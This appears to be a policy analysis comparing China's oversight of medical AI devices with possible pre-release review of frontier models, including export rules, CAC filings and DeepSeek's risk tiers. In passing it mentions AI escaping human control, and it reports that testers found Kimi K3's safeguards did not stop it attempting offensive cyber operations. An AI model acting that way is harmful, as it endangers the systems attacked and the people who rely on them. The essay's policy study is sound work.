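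The opposing case starts from China's binding AI regulations, which Sheehan and Singer say are meant mainly to control politically sensitive content and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. Before launching a chatbot, a developer has to prepare hundreds of questions about politics and history, but none about making a pathogen. The planned AI law is about "healthy development", and the framework puts innovation first. In 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its testing of frontier risks lagged behind America's.

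The second reading explains current law better than the first. The government already makes companies run detailed tests for political content before release, but it has not yet required similar tests for dangerous abilities. This is partly because there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon. But the CAC could require companies to repeat tests that Chinese institutions already run, even without setting a passing score.

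The first reading may better explain where the rules are heading. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escapes human control would also escape the party's control. A government that cares most about its own authority therefore has a strong reason to worry about such systems, and may start requiring tests for them without changing its priorities.

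## What medical AI oversight can show about the oversight of frontier models

A company can't sell a lung-nodule detector in China until the device regulator has seen evidence that it works. But different agencies oversee clinical AI and frontier models, and the dangers of a frontier model are much harder to measure, so this requirement doesn't show that the Chinese state could demand safety evidence before a frontier model is released, let alone that it probably will.

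### When one sector is evidence about the other

China's oversight of medical AI is good evidence about its oversight of frontier models if the same institutions oversee both, and if officials face similar incentives and have comparable information about harm in each case.

The institutions overlap only a little, mainly in ethics review, where the 2023 general measures apply to both hospitals and AI developers. Experience with nodule detectors can still show habits that Chinese ministries share, such as how they write rules and whom they hold responsible, but not how much CAC staff know about cyberattacks.

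The two fields are more alike in their number of companies. Four companies hold 38% of China's AI device approvals, so CMDE reviewers know their regular applicants well. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, against 4 American ones. A regulator could get to know 15 developers fairly well.

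Officials at the NMPA and the CAC share one incentive, because both agencies work for a government that wants its AI industry to grow, but they probably fear different things. An NMPA reviewer who approves a bad device may have to answer for injured patients. A CAC official is more likely to get into trouble over a chatbot's politically embarrassing answer than over a biological risk that no one has seen yet.

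Medical AI and frontier models differ most in the information available about harm. A trial can count the nodules that a detector misses, but the worst harms from a frontier model should be very rare, and tests are bad at measuring rare events. If none of n independent tests produces a harmful result, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests from users would produce about 3,000 failures. People who want to cause harm will also try requests that the testers didn't think of.

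### The two systems side by side

The table compares Class III medical software with a frontier model that a company offers to the public as a chatbot.

| | Class III medical software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | A stated medical purpose and risk class | Launch of a public service that can influence opinion |
| Evidence | Performance on patients' data, usually with a clinical trial | Mainly tests for harmful content and wrongful refusals |
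| Independent testing | Hospitals run the trials; official laboratories test samples of some devices | Local CAC offices may test the model; no outside test of dangerous abilities required |
| Control of updates | Regulator approves major changes | Company reassesses the model and reports changes |
| Inspection | Visits before and after approval, with national guidance on AI since November 2026 | CAC can demand explanations of data and algorithms |
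| Power to stop release | NMPA can refuse registration | CAC can withhold a filing number, but not for internal use |

In practice, the CAC's power to stop a public launch is close to the NMPA's, but the CAC learns much less about what the product can do.

The government may soon have another way to stop a release. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries formally proposed the export limits that officials had discussed with companies in July. The proposal would add 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of banned or restricted exports, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The rules would ban exporting models trained on "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

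The restrictions would apply to transferring the technology itself, for example by licensing a model or running it on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad.

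This is the closest China has come to a release control aimed at advanced models, but it is weak evidence of a safety review. The announcement came six days after the proposal, which would leave little time to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the rules focus on data, sensitive uses and computing power. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final list is unconfirmed.

### Four claims about capacity

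Device applications are evidence that Chinese regulators can obtain detailed information about a product before its release. The CAC also collects a lot of material through its filings. According to Pi and colleagues, an ordinary algorithm filing covers a service's effects on its users, while a large model's filing also covers its training data and how well the developer can control the model.

The best evidence against the claim comes from the period after release. The NMPA has little data on how often approved programs are wrong in hospitals, and the CAC's lists show almost no reported changes to models. The claim is therefore true only just before sale or launch. This is a bigger problem for frontier models, because developers replace them within months and may use their most capable ones internally long before launch.

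It is less certain that the state has the expertise to judge the information. In medicine, the CMDE has gained experience by reviewing more than 100 products. Expertise on frontier models is also growing outside the regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation in Beijing, reported in August that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. An earlier issue reported that a state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank considered loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

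These testers can't stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in the United States too. But since April 2024, the American government's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Chinese testing institutes don't appear to have similar links with the security services.

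Medicine shows that China can combine expertise and authority, since the CMDE's experts work for the agency that approves devices. But building this system took more than seven years, from the first review criteria for deep-learning devices in July 2019 to the national inspection points of November 2026. If a system for frontier models took as long from now, it would be complete in about 2034. The state can build the necessary expertise but hasn't yet given it to the agency that controls model releases.

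Coordination is weaker in both sectors. Chinese agencies can agree on joint rules, and two ministries turned a sensitive idea, the export proposal, into a draft within about three months. They do worse with cases that fall between their responsibilities. In medicine, the NHC wants AI in nearly every clinic by 2030, but the insurance authorities refuse to pay extra for it, and hospital language models often get no device review at all.

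Frontier models involve more powerful agencies than medical AI does, including the security ministries and the military. The Asia Society describes the system as "fragmented by design" because Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the CAC, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing manages industry. The state can coordinate its agencies when writing rules, but medical AI oversight gives little reason to expect them to work together smoothly on a dangerous model that several of them want to control.

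There is plenty of evidence that the state can enforce its decisions. Singer and Sheehan recount that during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, officials stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also report that Zhejiang's authorities screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders, and that some DeepSeek employees have had to hand in their passports. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that AI enforcement intensified this year, driven by labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

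However, officials can see a missing label or a share sale, while a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until someone tests for them. In medicine, too, there is little public evidence that inspectors have caught a fault in an AI algorithm. The state can punish violations it knows about, but its ability to discover technical ones is unproven.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China could certainly have stopped the open release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have considered the risk unacceptable. It is convincing that China could have stopped the releases, but the conclusion about officials' views assumes that they had assessed the risk. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but no Chinese rule required its developer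 to check for this before release. Officials may have accepted the danger or not known about it.

### Three claims about preferences

Strong evidence supports the claim that China builds rules in small steps. The NMPA began with review criteria for one kind of deep-learning software, then added a classification guideline, a broader registration guideline and inspection points. The CAC moved from guidance in 2021 to binding rules on particular applications, then to detailed technical standards in 2025.

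According to a University of Cologne blog post, the rules on companion chatbots added a security assessment, which providers must carry out when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. China may take the same approach to agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report by a major standards body that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards.

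China normally introduces technical rules in small steps, so tests of dangerous abilities would probably appear in a recommended standard before they became a condition of release. The best counter-evidence is the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI, which tried to impose very strict requirements all at once. But the CAC softened that draft within three months, and later softened several requirements for companion chatbots while strengthening the protection of children, so a strict draft doesn't reliably predict a strict rule. A political shock could still make the government skip a step.

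There is also good evidence that regulators want a named person or firm to be accountable for the result. In medicine, a doctor signs the diagnosis and a registered company is responsible for the device. A company that files an algorithm must name the person responsible for it and prove that this person works there. Pi and colleagues write that responsible individuals can face criminal liability in extreme cases.

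Naming someone as responsible doesn't guarantee that they have to pay for the harm, though. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under a Supreme People's Court opinion, the provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the court's commentary, the more autonomous the system is, the greater the duty of care on developers and providers compared with users. The standard is stricter for AI in physical machines such as robots.

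The preference works less well for frontier models. A doctor can reject a suggested diagnosis, but no one can check every step of an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. If a stranger downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer may have had no control over the attack and may not be legally at fault. Regulators who want someone to answer for such an attack would have to set duties for the developer before the model is released.

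The third claim is that China gives promotion and control to the same agencies. This is largely true in medicine, where the NHC sets targets for using AI and limits what it may do, and the NMPA reviews products while promising to support innovation. For general AI, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists industry development as a main task of MIIT, which also led the 2026 ethics measures. Local governments also pay companies to comply. Pi and colleagues found, for example, that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

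The CAC is the main counterexample. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the agency is mainly concerned with controlling information. Developing the industry is mostly left to other agencies. The claim therefore fits medicine better than frontier models, for which the CAC is the current gatekeeper. It would fit frontier models better if MIIT or the state planning agency took over part of that role.

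### Objections to the comparison

The comparison is weakened by the fact that medicine had an expert regulator before modern AI arrived. The CMDE already knew how to judge trials, inspect companies and refuse applications, so it only had to learn about a new kind of product. The CAC had experience with websites and censorship. It has learned a lot about AI companies since 2022, but that isn't the same as knowing how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. Medicine shows what a prepared agency can do, and to oversee frontier models China would need to prepare another one or lend the necessary experts to the CAC.

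Another objection is that medical harm is visible and local, while harm from a frontier model could be sudden, worldwide and hard to trace. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because medical harm can also be hard to trace. When software misses a nodule, for example, the hospital may record it as the doctor's mistake. The NMPA therefore requires evidence before anyone is harmed, and the same reasoning applies to frontier models.

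Chinese officials may also expect to learn from other countries' accidents. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, whose models are roughly six months ahead, would probably encounter new dangers first. Six months' warning might be enough to delay one release, but the medical system took seven years to develop, and the warning doesn't help with models that people have already downloaded.

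The difference in purpose is harder to overcome, because a frontier model has no single stated use for reviewers to test. But a regulator could organise the review around a short list of dangers instead of uses. DeepSeek has adopted a version of this idea for itself. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the company published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

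Under this policy, DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish openly without the safeguards that protect its own online service, since those safeguards don't come with the download. It then assigns the model a level for each danger:

| Level | The model's abilities in that area | Condition for open release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the safety tests that apply |
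| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, plus the committee's approval |

The committee has at least seven members, the same minimum as in a hospital. They come from DeepSeek's teams, including management, safety, legal and product development, and the committee invites outside experts when necessary. This kind of committee was first used to protect patients, but it now decides whether one of China's leading developers may publish its strongest models, and nobody outside the company checks the decision.

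Another weakness of the levels is that they compare a new model with existing ones, so L1 covers more dangerous models every time a stronger open model comes out. The NMPA's rule on updates avoids this drift by comparing each new version of a device with the last approved one. A fixed limit, such as a maximum score on a test of biological knowledge, would prevent it for frontier models.

National rivalry may be the most serious objection. When the NMPA delays a nodule detector, a company loses money and some hospitals wait, but if the CAC delays a frontier model, officials may fear that China is falling behind the United States. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of slower development as "fearmongering" after American AI leaders called for it in September 2026. Webster points out that open models also bring China foreign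 users and goodwill. A strict review could put both at risk.

Rivalry doesn't rule out review before release, however. In an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers to give it up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before launch, for reasons of national security. A Chinese review of the same length would be short compared with the six-month gap between the two countries' models. But rivalry gives a government reasons to keep its discoveries secret and protect its own networks first, so the review might look more like an intelligence assessment than a medical trial.

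### Automated driving as a check

Automated driving can help show whether medicine is typical, because it also involves physical risk and requires official approval. China has tested and deployed driverless cars more aggressively than any other country, according to The Star. Carmakers expected the government to approve certain automated systems in 2025 and began preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary sensors.

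In March 2025, a Xiaomi car that had been using its driver-assistance system crashed, killing three university students. Regulators then slowed their approvals, which delayed more advanced systems from other companies, even though the government wanted the industry to grow.

China's oversight of automated driving supports two of the findings from medicine. The state promotes a technology while controlling its approval, and it can make companies wait even after they have invested. But driving also suggests that the medical case understates how suddenly oversight can change. Officials can become much more cautious within months of a shocking accident, whereas medical AI has had no comparable public disaster in China and its rules have tightened gradually.

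For frontier models, the closest equivalent to a car crash would be a major cyberattack or biological incident that investigators traced to a Chinese model. Webster expects such an event could change officials' minds, though they might respond with specific safeguards instead of a ban on open release. But a car crash happens in one place and leaves a wreck to examine, so the response to crashes can't show how officials would respond to a danger that appears only in a laboratory test.

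### Cycles of control and rivalry between agencies

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods, with tighter control when leaders feel confident about both technology and the economy. The table shows these periods alongside developments in medical AI.

| Period | General AI policy | Leading agency | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–early 2020 | Heavy investment, few rules | Science ministry | First review criteria for deep learning |
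| 2020–late 2022 | Crackdown on technology companies | CAC | First approvals; classification and registration guidelines |
| Late 2022–early 2025 | Looser rules to help companies catch up | CAC, with the state planning agency gaining influence | Approvals rise from 26 in 2022 to 45 in 2024 |
| Since early 2025 | Undecided between control and growth | Unsettled | Targets for use in clinics; national inspection points |

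Medical AI doesn't follow the cycle closely. The NMPA wrote its first criteria when general AI policy was loosest, and annual approvals rose during and after the crackdown. This suggests that a technical regulator with settled procedures is less exposed to shifts in political mood. Frontier models don't have such a regulator, so their oversight is likely to be less steady than that of medical AI.

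The theory is a limited guide to the future because it rests on only a few turning points, and since 2025 its two main causes have pointed in opposite directions. DeepSeek's success made leaders more confident about technology, but the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan therefore don't predict whether control or growth will take priority.

Their account of rivalry between agencies is more useful for interpreting new rules. The order in which agencies sign a regulation partly reflects their influence, which affects budgets and careers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC. It has also promoted a procedure for officials to assess the economic effects of new rules, which gives it a way to question strict ones.

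The Asia Society sees the same rivalry in foreign trade. The commerce ministry may start a sensitive technology case, but the NDRC can intervene. Such competition could speed up frontier regulation, because an agency that writes the first rule gains influence. It could equally produce several partial rules, with no agency responsible for the whole risk.

### Signs of a move to approval before release

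The most informative signs are changes that would cost developers time or money:

| What to watch | Evidence for a move to prior approval | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The CAC requires results on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | These tests remain voluntary |
| Trigger | Review depends on computing power or abilities and covers internal use | Review still depends on public launch |
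| Institutions | One body can both test an unreleased model and stop it | Testing institutes only publish reports |
| Open models | Developers must pass safety tests before publishing weights | Export registration checks only data and destination |
| Updates | Major new versions need another review | The CAC's lists still show almost no changes |
| Decisions | The CAC holds back a model because of a dangerous ability | A model fails a serious test and comes out anyway |

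Some of these signs may appear soon. The final export list will show whether the ministries have added any safety tests. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects China may introduce different levels of control for open models, and officials could copy DeepSeek's three levels. The Asia Society thinks talks with the United States could push China to concentrate model testing in fewer, more powerful institutions. If a law or regulation creates such a body, the order of the signatures will help show which agency controls it.

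A refusal would be the strongest evidence, but outsiders might never hear of it, because the CAC publicly lists only the services that complete filing. An unexplained delay is ambiguous. For example, Concordia AI's newsletter noted a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September 2026, but a company might stage a release because of official pressure, its own safety concerns or a shortage of computing power.

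Other developments are easy to overrate. A growing number of filings or penalties for missing labels would show that the CAC is active, but not that it examines dangerous abilities. Speeches are also weak evidence. Xi warned in January 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", but Chinese companies continued to publish powerful open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the export proposal as a reminder that the government can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

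Approval before release is only one way China could tighten control. Webster notes that officials could instead require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. If the CAC made such safeguards compulsory and checked them only after launch, frontier models would face stricter rules without anything like the review a nodule detector must pass.
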